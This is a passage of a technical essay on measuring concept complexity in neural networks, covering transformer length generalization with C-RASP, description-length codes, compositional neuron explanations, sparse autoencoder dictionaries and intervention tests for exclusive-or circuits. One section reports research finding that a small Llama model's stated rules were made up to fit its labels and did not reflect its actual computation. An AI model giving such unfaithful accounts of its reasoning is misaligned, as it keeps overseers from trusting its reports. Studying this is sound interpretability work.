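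*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) proves that an idealised learner will eventually generalise to longer inputs on any task that a C-RASP program can solve. For each maximum length n, the learner considers transformers that answer correctly up to length n/2 and picks one that nearly minimises a penalty on layers, heads, precision and the size of the weights. For such a task, the penalty stays bounded as n grows, so the learner chooses from only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails at some length, so only correct ones remain once n is large enough. Ordinary training doesn't minimise this penalty, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it.

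The predictions were still accurate with ordinary training. Huang and colleagues tested 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 letters generalised to strings of up to 150 letters only on those 13.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides, for any regular language, whether it has a C-RASP program. The researchers tested transformers on 125 languages, using strings of up to 500 letters, and again the transformers generalized to longer strings on the languages with programs but not on the others. For each language, the researchers plotted the best of up to five successful runs, allowing up to 1,000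 random starts, so the result shows what training can achieve but not how it usually turns out.

Two of their languages have equally long definitions. One contains the strings made by joining copies of "ab" and "bbaa", and the other uses "ab" and "aabb". Transformers generalize to longer strings in the first language but not the second. The explanation uses a running total that goes up by one at each "a" and down by one at each "b", and counts how often each letter brings the total to each value. A program can catch every error in the first language with counts of this kind. In the second, they can't distinguish "aabbaabb", which is a member, from "abaababb", which isn't, because both strings have the same counts. The algebraic criterion shows that no other C-RASP program can recognize the second language either.

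### From whether a program exists to how long it is

Most of these tests concern whether a program exists, so they support C-RASP's choice of primitives more than program length as a measure of complexity. A version of parity with a limit on the number of a's tests length more directly. Full parity has no C-RASP program, but "an even number of a's, and at most 2k" has one that lists the allowed counts (0, 2, 4, and so on up to 2k). Transformers should therefore generalize to longer strings on this task, but in experiments they fail even at moderate k, such as 50.

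Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this by the program's size. The list has k + 1 cases, while "more than k a's" only has to store k in binary. For k = 1,000, that is 1,001 cases against about ten binary digits. They prove that the number of examples needed in two restricted versions of C-RASP is at most exponential in the program's size. The bound is therefore polynomial in k for counting but exponential in k for limited parity.

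The proof shows that if two programs differ, they disagree on some string that has a short compressed description, such as "a, repeated 1,000 times". A learner that sees every string with a description up to that length can therefore rule out all the wrong programs. This is only an upper bound, so it makes the failure on parity unsurprising but doesn't prove that the failure was inevitable.

Unrestricted C-RASP has no such bound. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that even for two-layer programs, the string length needed to tell programs apart grows faster than any computable function of program size. If we could compute such a length, we could check whether two programs are equivalent by trying every string up to it. That check is impossible in general, because C-RASP programs can encode equations in whole numbers, using counts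 as the variables, and no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution. For fixed-precision transformers, the paper proves that strings of exponential length are enough and sometimes necessary. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) leaves open whether some natural class between these two has usable bounds.

### The cost of translating between programs and networks

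If short programs always became small networks and the reverse, we could use either to measure complexity. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) proves one direction for a simple programming language. A program has an equivalent network with a description of at most

c₀ L³ V² log₂ B(N)

bits, where L is the program's length, V is its number of variables, B(N) bounds the values they take on inputs up to size N, and c₀ is a constant. The number of networks with descriptions of up to s bits is at most exponential in s. A network that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of fitting n random examples. The shortest network that fits the data is therefore probably accurate once n is well above s/ε.

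This bound doesn't preserve the order of two concepts, because doubling a program's length multiplies the limit by eight and the true size could be anywhere below it. *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks* (2023) gives translations in both directions between a broad class of networks, including ones with loops, and systems of Boolean rules that update repeatedly. The sizes are polynomially related, so a concept that needs an enormous rule system can't have a tiny network. But this is little help in comparing two concepts of similar size.

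An exact translation of a trained transformer can be far longer. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) convert small transformers into programs in another version of RASP, assuming that a simpler, linear operation can replace one of the standard steps. The exact program is exponentially large because it lists every path through the layers. They then delete whatever doesn't affect the output and require the shortened program to agree with the transformer on at least 90% of inputs. This often gives a short, readable program if the transformer still works on inputs longer than those it was trained on, but not if it fails on them.

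### Counting bits in the transformer itself

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, use the transformer as an interpreter. They fix most of its weights so that it can run any program, within limits set by its number of layers and input length. They store the program in extra tokens placed before the input. Describing a transformer that runs a z-bit program therefore takes z bits plus a constant.

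As the limits grow, the shortest description of the model and the data together is at most a constant longer than any other two-part code could achieve. Shaw and colleagues call a description length with this property asymptotically optimal. This result extends the invariance theorem to transformers, but the constant may be larger than the difference in description length between two concepts.

Shaw and colleagues also built a version that a standard training algorithm can minimise. It gives each weight a range of likely values instead of an exact one, so a weight takes fewer bits if its exact value matters less. Weights also take fewer bits if they cluster around a few shared values. They prove that this version is asymptotically optimal too, then test it on parity.

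| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ordinary | not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | description length | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | description length | 870 | 100% |

All three transformers fit the training data perfectly. The hand-built solution scores best on the objective, as it should, but training from random weights ended with a description over 3,000 times as long. So parity has a description of at most 870 bits in this transformer's own terms, but we can infer almost nothing from that number about what the trained transformer learned. A better training algorithm might close the gap, but until one does, we have to distinguish the shortest description a network could have from the one it has after training.

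### One architecture, many languages

The architecture doesn't determine a single language either. Shaw and colleagues also consider storing the program in the feed-forward weights instead of the extra tokens. The known upper bound on the description's length then grows with the square of the program's length, so a 1,000-bit program could take around a million bits to describe.

Two languages that can express the same concepts can give very different description lengths. Zetzsche and colleagues compare the version of C-RASP that matches fixed-precision transformers with a temporal logic that has "at some earlier position" but can't count. To recognise a string of 1,000 a's, the logic has to nest its operator 1,000 times, which suggests a transformer with 1,000 layers. C-RASP only has to count to 1,000, which suggests one layer, and in experiments one layer is enough. This result from training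 networks is a good reason to prefer C-RASP here, whereas comparing what the two languages can express gives no reason to prefer either.

Small design choices can also add primitives. Huang and colleagues show that C-RASP can't determine whether a string of a's has even length without positional information. If positions are labeled with two alternating values, the last label gives the answer. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes another variant, C\*-RASP, whose guarantees also allow for a growing vocabulary.

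Training also affects which rules a transformer favors. Deora and colleagues found that transformers with the same architecture favored the simpler rule only if simple sequences had been common in training. The architecture is therefore most useful for ruling languages out. A language that gives parity a short description and "every bit is true" a long one is a poor match for a transformer trained in the usual way. But many languages pass this test, and they can still differ on which of two ordinary features is simpler.

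### Letting the concepts choose the language

If we start from the concepts instead, we need a rule for when to add a primitive, because a language with a name for every concept would make every description short. The obvious rule is to count the language's definitions as part of the total length. Suppose a definition takes 30 bits and saves 5 bits each time a description uses it. Adding it shortens the total only if it is used at least seven times. If only one concept uses it, we should leave it out.

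*A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) applies the same accounting to a network's representations, which are lists of numbers. It looks for the shortest program that produces them by way of sentences in an invented language. The program has four parts:

- the language, which says which sentences are likely;
- the sentences, one for each representation;
- the semantics, which turns sentences into lists of numbers;
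- corrections for whatever the semantics gets wrong.

The compositionality of a set of representations is the total size of all four parts divided by the combined size of the semantics and the corrections. It is high if the representations carry a lot of information and a simple rule can build them from their sentences.

In an invented example, a network represents 1,000 objects, each with one of 10 colours and one of 10 shapes, using 640 bits per object. Naming an object's colour and shape takes about 6.644 bits, so the sentences for all the objects take 6,644 bits. If each representation is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, the semantics needs 20 parts, or 12,800 bits. Ignoring the few bits needed to describe the language and the addition rule, the compositionality is (6,644 + 12,800)/12,800, or about 1.5. If the 100 combinations have unrelated representations, the semantics has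 to list them all, which takes 64,000 bits, and the compositionality falls to about 1.1.

We can use this accounting to decide whether exclusive-or should be a primitive. The six types from earlier contain 70 concepts: 6 of type I, 6 of type II, 24 of type III, 8 of type IV, 24 of type V and 2 of type VI. In the grammar measured in bits, adding exclusive-or and "if and only if" saves 385 bits across all 70, while defining the two operators takes about 40 bits. So the best joint code includes them, mostly because type V concepts are common and their descriptions become much shorter.

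But languages without these operators fit Carcassi and Szymanik's networks much better. The joint code found a good language for the list of concepts, but a different language best predicted how hard those concepts are for networks to learn. If the list had contained only types III and IV, the operators would have made every description longer. To learn about a particular network, we need the concepts it has learned, and the method for finding them affects the answer. A "colour" primitive looks more useful if an autoencoder gives each colour its own feature than if it has a single feature for all colours.

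A joint code also needs an outer language for writing the definitions. An 829-bit interpreter, like the one for Brainfuck, is too long to ignore when comparing two features, but shared among 25,000 features it adds only 0.03 bits to each. The average complexity of a network's features therefore hardly depends on the outer language.

Individual lengths can change even when their average is stable. Suppose the list contains every concept that we can define with "red", "square" and "large". If we replace "square" with "matching" (red and square, or neither), those two concepts swap lengths, as before. The total doesn't change, because the same set of formulas describes the same set of concepts, with some formulas now assigned to different concepts. The joint code therefore gives no basis for choosing between these languages unless the network's own concepts are shorter overall in one of them,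 for example because many more depend on "square" than on "matching". A comparison between two features should therefore cover every language whose total is close to the shortest.

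## Checking a description against the model's internal representations

A formula can correctly predict a network's answer to every input and still misdescribe how the network gets those answers, because many different circuits give the same outputs. To find out whether a network builds a concept from the parts in a formula, we have to look for those parts inside the network and change them.

### Two circuits for exclusive-or

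"Red or square but not both" has two natural formulas: "(red or square) and not (red and square)", which subtracts the overlap, and "(red and not square) or (square and not red)", which adds two separate cases. Both have four literals, and each corresponds to a small network with two hidden units. Let a be 1 for red objects and 0 for others, and let b be 1 for squares and 0 for others. As before, r(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The subtracting network computes r(a + b) − 2r(a + b − 1), and the adding network computes r(a − b) + r(b − a).

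| Object | Hidden units, subtracting | Hidden units, adding | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither red nor square | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Red only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Square only | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Red square | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The total rank of the weights is also the same, so neither formula length nor rank distinguishes the networks, but their hidden layers differ. The subtracting network gives "red only" and "square only" the same activations, so no probe of its hidden layer can tell them apart, which the adding network's formula needs to do. The adding network gives red squares the same activations as objects with neither property, so no probe of its hidden layer can find "both", which the subtracting network's formula needs.

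Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on exclusive-or and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 parts that each gave the right answers on their own. Each part could be read as a circuit of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two formulas and looking for places in the network where each one fits. To test a placement, they copied a part's value from one input into the network's run on another and checked whether the answer changed as the formula predicted. The share of swaps that match the prediction is called intervention interchange accuracy. They found 159 placements with perfect accuracy, including some for each formula.

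In similar networks, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. It fell as networks had to compute more gates at once, up to about four. Some of the ambiguity probably comes from the task, because two properties give only four kinds of object, so a wrong formula has few chances to fail. Still, more than one formula can get a perfect score on this test.

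### Finding formulas for neurons

Most work on formulas for real neurons aims only to match when a neuron is active. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied 512 neurons in a network that recognises scenes in photographs. Their formulas used the operators "and", "or" and "not" to combine labels from a vocabulary of 1,105, covering scenes, objects, parts and colours that people had already marked on a set of images. They counted a neuron as active on the 0.5% of pixels where its activation was highest.

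They scored a formula by dividing the number of pixels where the formula is true and the neuron is active by the number where at least one holds. If a neuron is active on 100 pixels, a formula covers 150, and 50 are in both, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. They couldn't try every formula, so they used beam search, which extends each of the ten best formulas found so far by one label in every possible way, keeps the ten best results, and repeats.

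The average score rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten. One neuron's best single label was "bullring", which scored 0.05. With ten labels, the formula covered baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds but excluded football fields, and scored 0.17. The longer formula is a better description, but the scores are still low. If a formula scores 0.099 and covers as many pixels as the neuron, it misses 82% of the pixels where the neuron is active.

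Allowing longer formulas can't lower the best score, so a higher score doesn't show that the neurons compute these combinations. Mu and Andreas limited formulas to ten labels because longer ones added little. That limit isn't the neurons' description length, because the formulas don't pick out exactly the inputs that activate the neurons.

A better score can come with a less meaningful formula. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and found a formula of up to three labels for each range. The average score was 0.27 in the lowest range and 0.09 in the highest. But for 93% of the neurons they sampled in one network, the formula for the lowest range was a default such as "black or blue or grey". Untrained networks get the same kind of formula, so it doesn't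 show what a neuron has learned.

The choice of activation range also affects how simple a neuron looks. Mu and Andreas judged by hand that 31% of their neurons responded to unrelated things at the highest activations. When La Rosa and colleagues considered all five ranges, the figure was about 85%. One neuron's formulas involved windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation strengths.

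### What a guaranteed best formula guarantees

Beam search can miss the best formula if the labels in that formula score badly at first. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give a search that always finds the best formula. For each partial formula, it calculates an upper limit on the score that any extension could reach, and drops the formula if another is certain to score higher. With the hardest set of labels, the search took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as ordinary beam search. Trying every formula would have taken around 400 million hours.

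Beam search returned a non-optimal formula for 9%, 23% and 39% of the neurons in three networks. Where the optimal search found a different formula, the average score rose only from 0.073 to 0.077, from 0.046 to 0.049, and from 0.039 to 0.041. So search errors explain little of the poor fit, but they can change a formula's meaning. For one neuron, the optimal search replaced "(table or sink) and white" with "(white and table) or sink".

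The guarantee covers formulas of up to three different labels, added one at a time with "and", "or" or "and not". No formula of this form can express exclusive-or using only "red" and "square". Ending with "and square" makes the formula false for everything that isn't square, ending with "or square" makes it true for every square, and ending with "and not square" makes it false for every square. None of these is true of exclusive-or, and the same argument applies if the last label is "red". If the four kinds of object are equally common, the best formula for a perfect exclusive-or neuron is "red or square", with a score of 2/3. The search would correctly report this as the optimum, and a reader could easily conclude that the neuron computes a noisy "or".

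Some formulas also tie because none of the images distinguish them. For another neuron, "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room" and "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit" had the same score because no image showed a ball pit in a dining room. Only the second formula is true of such an image, so a researcher could make one and see whether the neuron responds. This test requires reading the neuron's activation but not changing anything inside the network. Mu and Andreas did something similar when they pasted words and image patches into inputs to change a network's answers. However, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) criticises them for not validating how well grounded the formulas are.

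### Labels decide which neurons look simple

Mu and Andreas describe one neuron with the formula "cradle or bus or fire escape". They think it detects vertical rails, but the dataset has no label for those. Adding one would reduce the formula from three labels to one without changing the neuron. Similarly, their study of a language network added a "neighbours" operator, which covers the five words closest in meaning to a given word, so a list of related verbs can count as one item.

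Changing the labelled images has a similar effect. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) labelled 123 neurons of one network twice, using two image sets that had different labels. For 60 of the neurons, the two results were very different. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with one set and "horse" with the other.

The mismatch is worse when the labels have little to do with what the network learned. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, studied a network trained only to identify bird species. When they described its neurons using a standard set of labelled scenes, some appeared to detect pool tables and cars. They then used a segmentation model, which marks regions of an image that match a given word, to label bird images with names of species, colours and body parts. On a scale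 from 1 to 5, people rated the relevance of the new descriptions at 4.30 on average, compared with 1.51 for the old ones.

This method lets researchers extend the vocabulary when they notice a gap. For example, one neuron in a scene network seemed to respond to shop windows, but its formula used "trade name" and "brand name". Its score rose when La Rosa and Gilpin added "shop" and "window shop". Adding words can reveal a shorter description, but it can't show that a neuron is complex, since the right word may still be missing.

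Ramaswamy and colleagues raise the separate problem that a label may be harder to learn than the class it helps explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". If a network learns to recognise bathrooms more easily than toilets, it probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by recognising toilets first. This is only indirect evidence, because they used another network's features to measure how learnable the labels were.

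### Reading formulas from the weights

We could avoid the problem of labels by looking for logical structure in the weights. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) did this in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, using small networks trained on formulas they had chosen. One network had 16 inputs, a hidden layer of 16 neurons and one output. Its formula put the inputs into eight pairs, joined each pair with "and", and joined the pairs with "or".

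The pairs were visible in the trained weights. Inputs 3 and 11, which form a pair, had positive weights into the same six of the neurons that raise the output. Each of those neurons had a negative bias, so it responded strongly only if both inputs were on. A neuron could serve several pairs (one served four), but two inputs from different pairs shared fewer neurons, so together they produced a weaker signal.

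To recover the formula, Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of the first layer's weights and matched each input to the other input with the most similar weights. With enough training data, this found nearly every pair without running the network. But the method assumes that the inputs come in pairs joined by "and", so it recovers only which inputs are paired.

The network also computes something much like exclusive-or, which the formula does not contain or need. In neurons that lower the output, the weights on the two inputs of a pair tend to have opposite signs. Such a neuron responds when one input is on without the other, and pushes the output toward "no". Very few of these neurons appeared when 90% of the training examples were members, so two networks can learn the same formula with different internal mechanisms if they are trained on different proportions of members.

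In another experiment, Adler and colleagues trained networks on formulas made of lists of alternatives joined by "and", such as "(a or b) and (c or d)", but the weights looked like lists of conditions joined by "or". A network can get the same answers by checking for the opposite formula, "(not-a and not-b) or (not-c and not-d)", and answering "no" if it is true. The two formulas are equally long, so their length wouldn't show which one the network had learned.

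Almost all of these results are for networks with one hidden layer. In larger tests, with four inputs in each group, errors appeared once the number of groups reached the number of hidden neurons. Language models have many layers, and for most of their features, nobody has a formula to compare with the weights.

### Logical operators in language models

*Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a study from Brown University, aims to find operators directly in a language model's activations. It uses the "wudsy" task from Piantadosi and colleagues, with a rule such as "yellow exclusive-or circle". One explanation treats exclusive-or as a single operation, and the other builds it from "and", "or" and "not". The plan is to search for directions in the activations that correspond to the parts of each explanation, then compare how accurately the two explanations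 predict what happens when activations are swapped.

This is the right experiment for deciding whether exclusive-or should count as a primitive, but the study has no results for it and so gives no evidence either way. A high score for one explanation would not settle the question, since Méloux and colleagues found two formulas with perfect scores in the same network.

The study has preliminary results on whether a model's stated rule is the one it uses. The researchers changed activations in a small Llama model so that its label for an object flipped, then checked whether its stated rule changed too. For the two rules they report, "not a circle" and "blue or a circle", the stated rule never changed. But when they replaced the label the model had just given, the stated rule changed about 90% of the time. So the model seems to have made up its stated rule at least partly to fit the label.

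They ran the first test only once per rule, and small models are bad at labelling objects and stating a rule in the same answer. A larger model may behave differently. But the result fits what Loo and colleagues found with exclusive-or, where GPT-4's stated rules were worse than its labels.

### When dictionaries disagree

The directions in a sparse autoencoder provide a vocabulary for describing other concepts without human labels. But the autoencoder's size affects which concepts get their own direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with objects that have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small autoencoder can have six directions, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, so that only one direction is active per object instead of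 two.

| Concept | Six directions | Nine directions |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | blue (1) | blue circle or blue square or blue triangle (3) |
| Blue square | blue and square (2) | blue square (1) |

The order of the two concepts reverses, although the network and its activations are the same. The larger dictionary is sparser, so training can favour it even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

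Something similar happens in real dictionaries. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first and found that many directions were combinations of simpler ones. A direction for "Einstein", for example, split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts describe how the direction is built but don't give a formula for when it is active, because "German and scientist and famous" is also true of Max Planck.

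Larger dictionaries contain some information that smaller ones lack. Leask and colleagues also took directions from a larger dictionary and added them to a smaller one, one at a time. Some made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what was already there, while others improved it by adding new information. A direction that adds new information may have no accurate description in terms of the smaller dictionary, however long the formula. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and suggest picking the size that suits the task.

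Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. The autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller autoencoders on GPT-2 and found more overlap. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, though most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none.

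Removing the features that reappeared across runs damaged the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But the unstable features weren't just noise, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, though each run divided that region into directions differently. As with "square" and "matching", which concepts have short descriptions depends on the vocabulary.

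The description length of an unstable feature therefore depends partly on the random starting point. Unstable features may also look simpler than they are. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for stable features, and a grammar like Boggust and colleagues' can match a fixed string with a single component. Researchers should check that a feature reappears across runs before comparing its description length with another feature's. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries from features that reappeared across runs, and after brief retraining these reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary dictionaries. They would make a better vocabulary than a dictionary from a single run.

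### Changing one part at a time

Suppose a feature's behaviour fits exclusive-or perfectly, and we want to know whether the network computes it by subtracting "both" from "at least one" or by adding "red only" and "square only". The sub-concepts in the formula it uses should be present in the layers before the feature. We can look for them with a linear probe, which is too simple to compute exclusive-or itself.

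A network can represent "both" for some other purpose, so finding a part doesn't show that the feature uses it. To test that, we change the part and see whether the feature changes. It's best to copy the part's new value from the network's run on another object, since the network might never produce a value we make up. The table gives each formula's predicted answers after a change. A formula that doesn't contain the part predicts no change.

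| Object | Change | If the network subtracts | If the network adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | turn off "both" | yes | no |
| Red only | turn on "both" | no | yes |
| Neither | turn on "red only" | no | yes |
| Red only | turn off "red only" | yes | no |

We can try the first change on the subtracting network from earlier, counting any output above ½ as "yes". Its second hidden unit is 1 for a red square and 0 for an object that is only red. Replacing the 1 with the 0 raises the output from 0 to 2, so the answer becomes "yes", as the subtracting formula predicts. The output is 2 rather than 1 because the first unit counts the object's properties, whereas the formula uses only whether it has at least one.

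A probe could also find "both" in the first unit, which is 2 only for red squares. If we replace that 2 with the 1 from an object that is only red, the output falls to −1 and the answer stays "no". So a probe can read "both" from either unit, but only the second unit affects the answer as "both" does in the formula.

If all four answers match one column, we have good evidence for that formula over the other, though a third formula might also pass. Testing several parts at once, on many inputs, gives a wrong formula more chances to fail. We should also change everything outside the proposed parts and check that the feature doesn't respond. Méloux and colleagues recommend a standard like this, under which an explanation must account for the components it leaves out.

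That extra check matters if a network contains both circuits. Suppose its output is the average of the two circuits' outputs. Turning off "red only" for an object that is only red then lowers the output from 1 to ½, halfway between the two predictions, and each formula correctly describes half of the network. If the output uses only one circuit, a probe will still detect the parts of the other, but changing them won't affect the output.

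For a feature of a language model, we would take the parts from a dictionary and repeat the test with dictionaries from other runs. If the result depends on the dictionary, we have learned something about the dictionaries but can't yet choose a formula.

The feature might also stay the same under all four changes. A unit that squares its input can compute exclusive-or in one step, as (a − b)², without any sub-concepts. In a network that does this, exclusive-or is a primitive, and "red or square but not both" should count as two literals instead of four. But failing to find sub-concepts is weaker evidence than changing one and seeing the feature respond, because they may be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.
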